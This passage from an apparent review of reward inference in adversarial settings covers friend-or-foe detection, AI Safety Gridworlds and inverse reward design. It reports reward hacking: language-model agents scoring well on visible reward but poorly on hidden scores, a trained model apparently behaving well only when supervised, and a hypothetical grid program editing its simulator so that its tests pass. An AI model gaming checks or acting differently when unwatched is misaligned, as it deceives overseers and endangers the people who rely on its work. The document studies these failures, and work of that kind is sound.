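The equilibrium guard does slightly worse than the trusting guard against an honest thief, but the thief gains nothing by feinting against it. In equilibrium, the thief feints half the time, which leaves the guard's belief at one half, as in the prize game.

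### The network-defence experiment

The main test was a simulated attack on a computer network. An *attack graph* has a node for each condition an attacker might achieve, such as control of a particular machine, and an edge for each exploit that leads from one condition to another. At every stage the attacker picked exploits to try and the defender picked exploits to block. An unblocked exploit worked with probability 0.8. The attacker had one of ten possible intents, which determined how much each condition was worth.

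Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs of each size from six to ten nodes. The largest instances had 64 states and 676 actions for each side. The researchers compared their defender with one that had inferred an intent from records of earlier attacks and always played the equilibrium strategy for that intent. The inferred intent generally differed from the attacker's actual intent.

Attackers earned less on average against the defender that learned during the attack. This result wasn't guaranteed, because an attacker has more opportunity to deceive such a defender. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker has to stop deceiving at some point, since it can only collect the reward for the real target by going for it.

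The experiment is a weak test of the full method, though. The comparison defender assumed the wrong intent for the attacker and could not correct it, so almost any defender that updated its belief might have beaten it. A more informative comparison would have been a defender that learned during the attack but, like the trusting guard, assumed every move reflected the attacker's real objective. The reward function is also slightly odd because, to keep the game zero-sum, it credits the attacker with whatever the defender spends on blocking, whereas most real intruders gain nothing from that spending.

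### Conflict does not always mean silence

How much the informed player should reveal depends on the payoffs. Let p be the uninformed player's belief and u(p) the informed player's value in a single round if she ignores her private knowledge. In the guessing stage of the prize game, u(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is 0.5 when the guesser has no idea and 0 when the guesser is certain, so the informed player lowers her value by revealing anything.

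*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) gives a zero-sum example in which the informed player should instead reveal everything at every stage, because acting on the knowledge is worth more than hiding it. In this example u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at even odds and 0 at certainty. The hidden quantity changes over time in these games, so the belief drifts. In another example, the informed player does best to hide for a while and start revealing some information once the belief reaches a certain point. The idea goes back to the game theorists Aumann and Maschler, who showed that an informed player in a repeated zero-sum game should sometimes release information gradually.

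A helper can ask what the person wants and expect a useful answer. In a zero-sum game, however, talking before play can only help the uninformed player reduce the informed player's payoff, as *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) points out. An informed opponent therefore has no reason to give an informative answer, and the learner can only learn from actions that the opponent could not profitably avoid.

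### Learning from recorded matches

A separate line of research also infers rewards from zero-sum play, but its learner is a spectator. The players know each other's rewards and hide nothing from the spectator, whose difficulty is that competitive behaviour is a poor guide to preferences if read naively. In the zero-sum kitchen, the person goes to the coffee one time in three although she likes it more. An observer who ignored the robot would conclude that she prefers tea. An observer who knows that she is playing an equilibrium can reason that she goes to the coffee with the probability x that leaves the robot indifferent, which means

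x × (value of coffee) = (1 − x) × (value of tea)

With x = 1/3, coffee must be worth twice as much to her as tea, which is correct.

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) apply this reasoning to games with many states. They assume the observer knows both players' complete strategies. The equilibrium conditions then become linear constraints on the rewards, and the method picks the rewards that are most probable under a Gaussian prior among those that satisfy the constraints. They tested the method on a version of Littman's soccer game with 800 states and an added option to shoot from a distance. The observer had to infer where the goals were and how likely a shot was to succeed from each square.

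The observer's prior strongly affected the results. Lin and colleagues varied the observer's initial guess about the rewards and whether the observer knew their structure, chiefly that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands. They then had a new player use the inferred rewards against one of the observed players, in a game where the ball changed hands less easily. Each cell gives the average error in the inferred shooting probabilities, followed by the new player's share of decided games.

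| Initial guess | Structure unknown | Structure known |
|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 0.45, 0% | 0.07, 49.6% |
| Goals are somewhere along the end columns | 0.22, 37.6% | 0.04, 49.7% |
| Exact goal squares | 0.21, 37.6% | 0.03, 49.2% |

A player who knew the true rewards won 50 per cent of the time, and one who moved at random won 23 per cent. Using rewards inferred from a poor guess without knowing the structure led to fewer wins than moving at random, but knowing the structure made up for even the poorest guess.

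A player's objective is in one respect easier to infer in a zero-sum game than in other games, because the minimax solution is unique. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) point out in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that this uniqueness doesn't carry over to games with mixed motives. In those games, an observer must also know which kind of equilibrium the players have settled on, and can't learn this from their actions.

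Real players rarely play an exact equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, therefore look for rewards under which the recorded players do nearly as well as equilibrium players would. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where two predators chase two prey, a game with 390,625 states. The recorded players made a wrong move 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the time. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.65 to 0.68, while two earlier methods, one of them Lin and colleagues', never got above 0.28. The comparison may understate how well the earlier methods work, because Wang and Klabjan had to adapt both to neural networks to handle a game this large. Their own method also benefited from a prior that assumed the predators' reward falls as their average distance from the prey grows.

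These results hold only if the players don't care who is watching. A soccer player who knows that the spectator will be the next opponent has a reason to play misleadingly, even if it means losing some goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers both how to infer the objective of an adversary's radar from its behaviour and how to design a radar that hides its objective from such inference.

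### What the learner does with the answer

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that updates its estimate of an adversary's goals after each observation, fast enough to plan against the adversary in real time. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies similar inference to people who attack computer systems. It starts from the standard formulation, in which the observed agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. That formulation does not account for attackers who act to mislead observers about their objective.

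The kitchen example shows how much such knowledge affects the person observed. Suppose the opposing robot wrongly believes that she prefers tea. To keep her from the tea, it stands at the coffee end two-thirds of the time, which opens the coffee cupboard, so she gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 by always going there. Once the robot learns that she prefers coffee, it opens the coffee cupboard only one-third of the time, and her reward falls back to 0.3. The same discovery by a helper raises her reward from 0.45, when it wrongly takes her to the tea, to 0.9. A test that scores only the accuracy of a robot's beliefs about her could not distinguish the two robots.

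There is less theory for cases between these extremes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relation between the two agents' reward functions, as when a car and a pedestrian cross the same junction. Its algorithm alternates between fitting a reward function to the other agent's behaviour and adjusting the learner's policy to increase the learner's own reward. It models the other agent as a player that responds to both reward functions but does not try to control what the learner believes. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian who pretends not to have seen the car so that it will brake.

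Giving every machine the defender's caution as a safeguard can lower the reward when the agents share a goal. In the original prize game, both agents want the prize found and the person points truthfully. A partner that followed her only 60 per cent of the time would cut their joint reward from 1.2 to 0.8.

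## Telling whether another party is helping or opposing

In both the assistance game and its zero-sum counterpart, the designer decides in advance whether the other agent is a partner or an opponent. A deployed machine often has to work this out for itself. If it guesses wrong, it either trusts someone who gains from misleading it or turns down useful help.

### A test suite with two scores

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for safety problems, including this one. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, where an agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. In several of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. Every environment also has a second score, the *performance function*, which measures what the designers actually want and is never shown to the agent.

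In four of the suite's eight problems, the reward differs from the hidden score. In the absent-supervisor task, for example, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal across a penalty tile. The reward deducts 30 points for this only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, and the agent can see whether one is there. The hidden score always deducts the 30 points. Leike and colleagues call such tasks *specification problems* because the reward leaves out part of what the designers want. In the other four, the *robustness problems*, the two scores are the same and the difficulty comes from the environment. The friend-or-foe task is a robustness problem, so its reward accurately measures how well the agent is doing.

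DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds* code repository gained two more environments by October 2020, but its change log lists no change to the friend-or-foe task.

### Three rooms and two boxes

Each episode of the task goes as follows.

1. The agent starts in a green, white or red room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward.
2. A placer has already chosen the box in secret. In the white room it chooses at random. In the green room the placer is a friend, and in the red room it is a foe.
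3. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. The friend puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to choose, and the foe puts it in the other one.
4. The agent walks to a box, and the placer updates its prediction.

Suppose the placer's new estimate is four-fifths of its old estimate plus one-fifth of the latest choice, starting from even odds. After the agent picks the left box once, the placer estimates a 0.6 probability that it will pick left again, and after a second time 0.68. An agent that keeps picking the left box therefore finds the reward every time with the friend and never with the foe. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it finds the reward half the time with either. This is why the usual advice is to be predictable with a friend and random with a foe.

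Randomising is the best policy against this foe only for an agent that doesn't remember its earlier choices. Suppose an agent remembers its last choice and alternates between the boxes. The foe's estimate for the left box goes to 0.6, 0.48, 0.58, 0.47 and so on, so the foe always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. It therefore puts the reward in the other box, which is the one the agent chooses next.

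| Agent's policy | With the friend | With the foe |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same box | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Alternate boxes | 0% | 100% |

(The figures exclude the first episode, when the placer has no earlier episodes to learn from.) The policy that beats the foe completely is therefore the worst one to use with the friend.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners without memory, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room. Both usually found the best policy with the friend. A2C learned to randomise and did almost optimally in all three rooms. Rainbow is designed to settle on a single best action, so instead of learning to randomise in the foe's room, it walked into a wall until the random moves added for exploration during training pushed it left or right. This stopped working well once the training procedure had phased out most of those moves. Because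 the agents were trained separately in each room, neither had to recognise which placer it was facing and switch policies.

### Language models in the same rooms

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the suite to four language models as text. The prompt showed each model the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves and its last four steps, but did not explain the task or the rewards. Each model played 100 episodes per environment. The 2017 paper estimates the maximum friend-or-foe score at about 40.

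| Model | Friend-or-foe score | Right box, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 27.7 | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 38.4 | 85% |

The last column is not in the paper. It rests on the assumption that the right box is worth 50 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the walk subtracts four or five points, which fits the averages and spreads that Çağatan and Zhao report. On that assumption, choosing a box at random would score about 21 on average, so GPT-4.1-mini's 22.3 out of 40 is little better than chance.

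The top score is harder to explain. A model with no memory of earlier episodes can expect to win at most half the time against the foe. Even if it always found the reward in the other two rooms, it would succeed in only 83 per cent of episodes, assuming equal visits to each room. No model could achieve that in practice, because the white room's placer chooses at random. Qwen3-235B-Thinking may have visited the friend's room more often, or the foe may have lost its record of past choices between episodes. A single score for all three rooms doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that any of these models can tell a friend from a foe.

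Newer models have overtaken all four. Çağatan and Zhao did not test OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which the company announced in September 2026.

### The gap between seen and hidden reward

The same four models did worse on several tasks where the two scores differ.

| Task | Model | Seen reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
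| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Off switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the tomato task, an agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. In the off-switch task, a tile in the agent's path stops it half the time, and an agent that accepts this scores well on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so because it mistook the letter marking the tile for an object to collect.

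Çağatan and Zhao found that models in the absent-supervisor task took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The gaps therefore arose because the models did not identify the tile as forbidden, not because they cheated when unsupervised. An agent that always takes the shortcut loses the 30 points in about half its episodes, while the hidden score deducts them every time. This produces a gap of about 15, close to the 14.7 for GPT-5-mini.

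Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to increase the seen reward, but did not train any on the friend-or-foe task. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both measures. In the boat-race task, meant to reward laps of a track, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earned a seen reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer history did not remove the failures on the tasks where the researchers tried them.

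In the absent-supervisor task, two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, roughly what an agent gets by always taking the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although the budget ran out before its training had converged. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap between reward and hidden score to a failure of exploration, in which the models find the shortcut at once and never try the safe route. The larger model's averages suggest a different explanation, because they are close to the 42 and 27 that an agent would get by taking the long way when watched and the shortcut when unwatched. If the model did this, training produced the behaviour that the task was designed to detect.

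### A definition of friend and foe

In the friend-or-foe task, the room's designers know which placer is which. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, ask how an agent could tell from its own data. They classify an environment by how it responds to the agent's *private strategy*, the probabilities with which the agent intends to choose each action. An indifferent environment behaves the same whatever the strategy is. A friendly one adapts to the strategy to raise the agent's payoff, and a hostile one adapts to lower it. The environment might know the strategy from past experience or by spying.

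Let x be the agent's action, z the environment's, and U(x, z) the agent's payoff. Each side starts from a baseline strategy P₀ and moves to a new strategy P. Both are coupled through one objective:

J = E[U(x, z)] − (1/α) D(P(x) ‖ P₀(x)) − (1/β) D(P(z) ‖ P₀(z))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a strategy and its baseline. The agent maximises J. The environment also maximises it if β is positive, which makes it a friend, and minimises it if β is negative, which makes it a foe. The size of β determines how strongly the environment can react, and α does the same for the agent. For a fixed agent strategy, the environment's best response is

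P(z) ∝ P₀(z) exp(β × the agent's expected payoff if the environment does z)

This is the softmax rule again, except that the environment is choosing according to the *agent's* payoff.

Ortega and Legg apply this to a slot machine with two arms, only one of which pays 1 in each round. By default, the machine puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4. If a friendly machine with β = 1 knows that the agent will pull arm 1, this probability becomes

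0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

The average rewards for several agent strategies are:

| Machine | β | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | Half the rounds on each, in a fixed order | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

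The last two strategies pull each arm equally often, but only the fixed order reveals a difference between the machines. An agent that protects itself by choosing arms with a coin toss gets the same reward from all four machines, so it can't tell which one it has. To find out, it has to be predictable for a while and risk being exploited.

An agent that only has to decide whether a machine is friendly or hostile can do so quickly. Each reward from arm 1 multiplies the odds that the machine is friendly by 0.64/0.20, or just over 3, so three rewards in a row raise the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.97. But an indifferent machine that happened to favour arm 1 would produce the same record. Ortega and Legg's test for this is to keep the agent's action the same and change the strategy that produced it. The friendly machine rewards arm 1 with probability 0.40 when the agent chose it by tossing a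 coin, and 0.64 when the agent was certain to choose it. An indifferent machine rewards it with the same probability in both cases. In general, if the environment's action carries information about the agent's strategy beyond what the agent's own action reveals, the environment is reacting to the strategy.

The definition measures friendliness by the agent's own payoff. This is a serious limitation for a helper, because someone who stops a robot from collecting a mistaken reward would count as a foe.

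The best choice also depends on how friendly the other party is. In a second experiment, Ortega and Legg used a machine with four arms, and the arm with the highest average payoff also had the least variable payoff. An agent should choose that arm if the machine is indifferent. As the machine became friendlier, the best choice shifted to arms with more variable payoffs, because a friendly machine can improve those more easily. An agent that treated the friendly machine as indifferent would therefore have done worse than it could.

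### Predicting what the other will do

An agent can also model the other party explicitly. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, extend the ordinary Markov decision process with a set of actions b for an opponent and the agent's prediction p(b | s) of what the opponent will do in state s. They call the result a *Threatened Markov Decision Process*. The agent learns a value for every pair of actions by the update

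Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a, b) + η [r(s, a, b) + γ max over a′ of E[Q(s′, a′, b′)]]

where η is the learning rate and the expectation is over p(b′ | s′). It then usually chooses the action whose value is highest when averaged over p(b | s). If the right box pays 50 and the wrong one costs 50, and the agent thinks the reward is on the left with probability 0.7, the left box is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20.

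An agent can predict its opponent's actions using different levels of reasoning. A level-1 agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action, and can give old observations less weight to keep up with changes in the opponent's behavior. A level-2 agent assumes the opponent is a level-1 learner and simulates what such a learner would do next.

Gallego and colleagues tested both in a simplified version of the foe's room. An ordinary Q-learner, which has no model of the opponent, lost to the foe. A level-1 agent that mostly relied on the last five placements averaged 0, the same as tossing a coin. The level-2 agent earned a positive reward, even though the real foe differed slightly from the learner it simulated. This was possible because a foe that relies on smoothed counts is predictable, as the alternating policy shows.

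The level-2 agent started from the assumption that the placer's reward was the opposite of its own, and the experiment did not include the friend's room. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can beat a known foe, not whether it can recognise one. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* that an older method, friend-or-foe Q-learning, also requires the agent to know in advance whether it faces a friend or a foe. They propose keeping several opponent models and averaging over them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar mixture, whose weights the agent adjusts during play because it usually does not know what type of opponent it has. An agent using such a mixture can recognise help only if the designer includes a model of a friend.

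### What each mistake costs

In the prize game, the guesser does best to follow a friend's step every time, and to follow an opponent's 60 per cent of the time if the opponent anticipates its policy. Using each policy with each kind of agent gives the guesser these rewards:

| Guesser's policy | Informed agent is a friend | Informed agent is an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 1.2 | −1 |
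| Follows 60% of the time | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Each mistake loses the guesser 0.4, so it should trust the other agent if it believes a friend is more likely than an opponent. In general, if trusting a friend gains G and trusting an opponent loses L, the guesser should trust when the probability of a friend is above L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, that threshold is 0.9.

An agent can discover that it has trusted a foe more easily than that it has distrusted a friend, because trusting a foe soon lowers its rewards. An agent that distrusts a friend and chooses by coin toss gets exactly the reward it expected, so it has no evidence that it could do better.

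Distrusting another party can also make it hostile. When Gallego and colleagues paired a learner without memory with a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting, and each lost 2 per round. A learner that remembered the previous round, paired with the same tit-for-tat player, discovered that the other player was responding to its moves and learned to cooperate, which reduced the loss to 1 per round. This is a reason for a helper to record its own behaviour as well as the other party's, because a person who has stopped cooperating may be reacting to something the helper did.

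A strategic foe can exploit any test of this kind by behaving well until the agent trusts it, much as the thief in the museum example gains from a feint. The figure of 0.97 after three rewards depends on the assumption that the machine's attitude is fixed. A foe that expects a larger prize later can give away three small ones first, so good behaviour when little is at stake is weak evidence that a party will behave well when the stakes are high.

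## Treating a written reward as evidence of what was meant

Most robots are given an objective written by a designer, so they don't have to infer one from someone's behaviour. But the reward she writes, the *proxy reward*, is seldom exactly what she wants maximised. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The program therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve both measures but make a serious blackout more likely.

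A designer can patch a flaw like this once she has seen it, but she can't list every flaw in advance. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat the proxy as evidence of what she wants. She chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so it is good evidence for that environment but may be no evidence at all for others.

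### From the proxy back to the true reward

Suppose the reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The true weights are θ and the weights the designer writes are θ̃. Let φ(θ̃) be the average feature counts of a robot that pursues θ̃ in the training environment M. The designer is more likely to write a proxy if the resulting behaviour scores well by the true weights:

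P(θ̃ | θ, M) = exp(β θ·φ(θ̃)) / Z(θ)

This is the softmax model again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of a step, and β is now the designer's reliability. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ·φ(θ′)) over every proxy θ′ she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

new belief in θ ∝ [exp(β θ·φ(θ̃)) / Z(θ)] × old belief in θ

For example, suppose a robot in training can reach its target by crossing either two cells of grass or four cells of dirt. The designer knows that the penalty for each dirt cell is 1. The robot assigns equal probability to the four combinations in which the true penalty is 1 or 3 for a grass cell and 1 or 10 for a lava cell. The designer could have written any of the four. She writes 3 for grass and, since she isn't thinking about lava, gives it the same penalty as dirt, 1. The robot takes the dirt route.

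| | Grass costs 1 | Grass costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grass route** | −2 | −6 |
| **Dirt route** | −4 | −4 |

The dirt route is worth −4 under every θ, so the numerator alone wouldn't change the robot's belief. The belief changes because Z(θ) accounts for what the designer passed up. The other route is worse than the dirt route if the grass penalty is 3, but better if it is 1. With β = 1, the belief that the penalty is 3 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Neither route contains lava, so her choice is equally likely under both lava penalties, and the belief about lava stays at 0.5.

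Z(θ) has only four terms here, but it would have infinitely many if the weights could take any value. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave, and the robot needs the total for every θ it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies. The second sums over possible paths instead of proxies, which amounts to pretending that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. In the grass example, the second approximation also gives 0.88.

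### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The robot is now on a map where the straight route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses ten dirt cells.

| | Lava costs 1 | Lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight route** | −4 | −13 | −8.5 | −13 |
| **Detour** | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally goes straight. So does one that maximises the average, since averaging over the belief is the same as planning with a single lava cost of 5.5. The uncertainty affects the plan only if the robot is *risk-averse*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the belief and choose the path ξ with the best worst case:

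maximise over ξ: the minimum over sampled θ of θ·φ(ξ)

This robot takes the detour.

This rule can fail because the worst case depends on what the robot compares each path with. If it scores paths relative to the straight route, the detour is 6 worse when the lava penalty is 1 and 3 better when the penalty is 10. The detour's worst case is then −6 and the straight route's is 0, so the cautious robot walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the behaviour from the training environment worked best. In the example, that behaviour is worth −4 under every θ, so subtracting it doesn't change how the paths rank, and the robot still takes the detour.

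They also found that taking the minimum separately at each step was more robust than taking it once for the whole path. A path-wide minimum protects the robot only if a single sampled θ assigns low reward to every dangerous terrain.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers counted the runs in which each robot touched lava. They tried four versions of the task:

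- The robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava was absent from training.
- The robot had two sensors that agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava feature, only noisy readings of 50 numbers per cell. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 sample readings from dirt, grass and the target.
- The readings were the same, but the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and attached rewards to its output.

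The robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava more often than the literal robot in the first two versions, with much the same result in the third. The fourth was far harder for every method. The classifier had to assign each lava cell to one of three familiar terrains, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target. The paper plots the rates without stating them, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

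The measure also favors caution because it ignores whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The comparison did not include a simple rule such as "avoid any terrain that was absent from training", which might have performed equally well in the first version. No human designer took part, and in the first two versions the researchers picked the proxy at random.

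### Writing one reward per environment

The lava cost stays uncertain because no training map contains lava. The obvious remedy is to add maps, but a designer who must find one reward for all of them often corrects the behaviour in one map and breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate proxy for each environment and combine the evidence:

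new belief in θ ∝ P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ) × old belief in θ

Suppose the designer uses the lava map above as a second training map and writes a proxy that makes the robot take the detour. The belief that lava carries a penalty of 10 rises from 0.5 to 0.997. This map contains no grass, so the belief about grass stays at 0.88, its value after the first map.

Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them jointly. They tested 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments, and people rated it much easier. Some of this gain might have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather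 than from dividing up the work, so the researchers also gave the jointly written rewards the same Bayesian treatment. The separate rewards still did better.

The advantage of separate rewards depends on how well the problem divides. In follow-up studies with five terrain types, separate rewards did better than a joint reward when each map contained three or four of the types, but about the same when each map contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they never had to decide what they wanted. Ratner and colleagues' robot plans with the average of its belief about the reward, so it would not be cautious about a terrain missing from every map.

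### Asking the designer

A proxy mainly shows which behaviour the designer thinks is *best* in training, but the robot may also need to know how she ranks the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one. She dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them, because the program never picked one while she was tuning it. The program can discover her dislike by making her choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her answer shows how much she minds flying overnight, even though neither flight is her favourite.

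The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

where H is entropy. The first term favours questions whose answers the program can't predict. The second removes questions that Alice would answer more or less at random, which are also unpredictable but teach it nothing.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer in a flight-booking task and a navigation task, each with 20 features, and measured regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen ones with a few options each led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions expected to be most informative lowered regret further. All the answers came from the simulated designer, which was exactly as reliable as the program assumed.

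Even the best question about the training environment can't reveal how bad lava is if the environment contains none. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) therefore have the robot propose the next environment. Fourteen robotics experts revised their rewards for a simulated lane-changing car over four rounds. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the robot chose the most informative environments than when it chose random or crowded ones. Some of the most informative environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other cars. But the robot can only propose what its simulator contains, so a person still has to think of including lava in the simulator.

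### Excessive caution

A worst-case planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose the unfamiliar cells might also be gold, worth +8 each, and all three possibilities are equally likely. The average value of the straight route rises from −8.5 to −4, but its worst case remains −13, so the robot still walks round.

The probability of the worst case affects the planner only by changing the chance that it appears in the sample. If the robot gives a dangerous weight a probability of only 1 per cent, a sample of 10 weights includes it about a tenth of the time, while a sample of 500 almost always does. A designer who increases the sample size for accuracy therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

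A gentler rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a robot that has learned from demonstrations and doesn't know the reward of one tile. On average, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round it is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the robot goes round. In the lava example, subtracting half a standard deviation is enough to make the robot detour. If the cells might be gold, the robot goes straight under the same rule, because the straight route still scores about −7.7 and the detour scores −10.

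Another way to limit caution is to restrict which rewards count as plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a *reference policy*, some existing way of behaving. They prove that a new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²)

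where G is the gain in proxy reward and D, a chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. Rewards are in standard deviations. For G = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 if r = 0.9. If r = 0.6 it is −0.2, so a policy that looks clearly better by the proxy could be worse in fact.

In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. But the guarantee doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits, such as lava, and the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9.

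### A missing truth or a wrong designer model

Inverse reward design, like the assistance game, needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of the features represents what the designer wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a milder version of this error. The simulated designer's true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program modelled it as a simple weighted sum. The program ended up with little uncertainty but high regret in new environments. A risk-averse planner wouldn't have helped much, since it responds to uncertainty. The program did well when it allowed for combinations, even though the designer still answered questions only about simple weighted sums.

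The assumed β matters here as it did in the kitchen example. In the grass example, the robot's belief that the penalty for grass is 3 has probability 0.55 if it assumes β = 0.1 and 0.998 if it assumes β = 3. If the designer mistyped the weight, the robot that assumes β = 3 is nearly certain of the wrong answer. The model also treats her mistakes as independent, but a real designer may forget the same thing in every environment, in which case writing ten proxies would give the robot ten pieces of misleading evidence.

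### What is proved about optimising a proxy

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain before a very capable agent can optimise it safely. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes does little good and little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. Its expected true reward is V₀. An agent that knows its environment thoroughly but optimises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants, and its expected true reward may be far lower. A catastrophe is an expected reward below some threshold V† between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must satisfy

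bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. ε is the expected reward from optimising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. Roughly, D measures how hard it is to identify an acceptable outcome, and 1/p is how many acceptable outcomes the agent must list to find one it can achieve.

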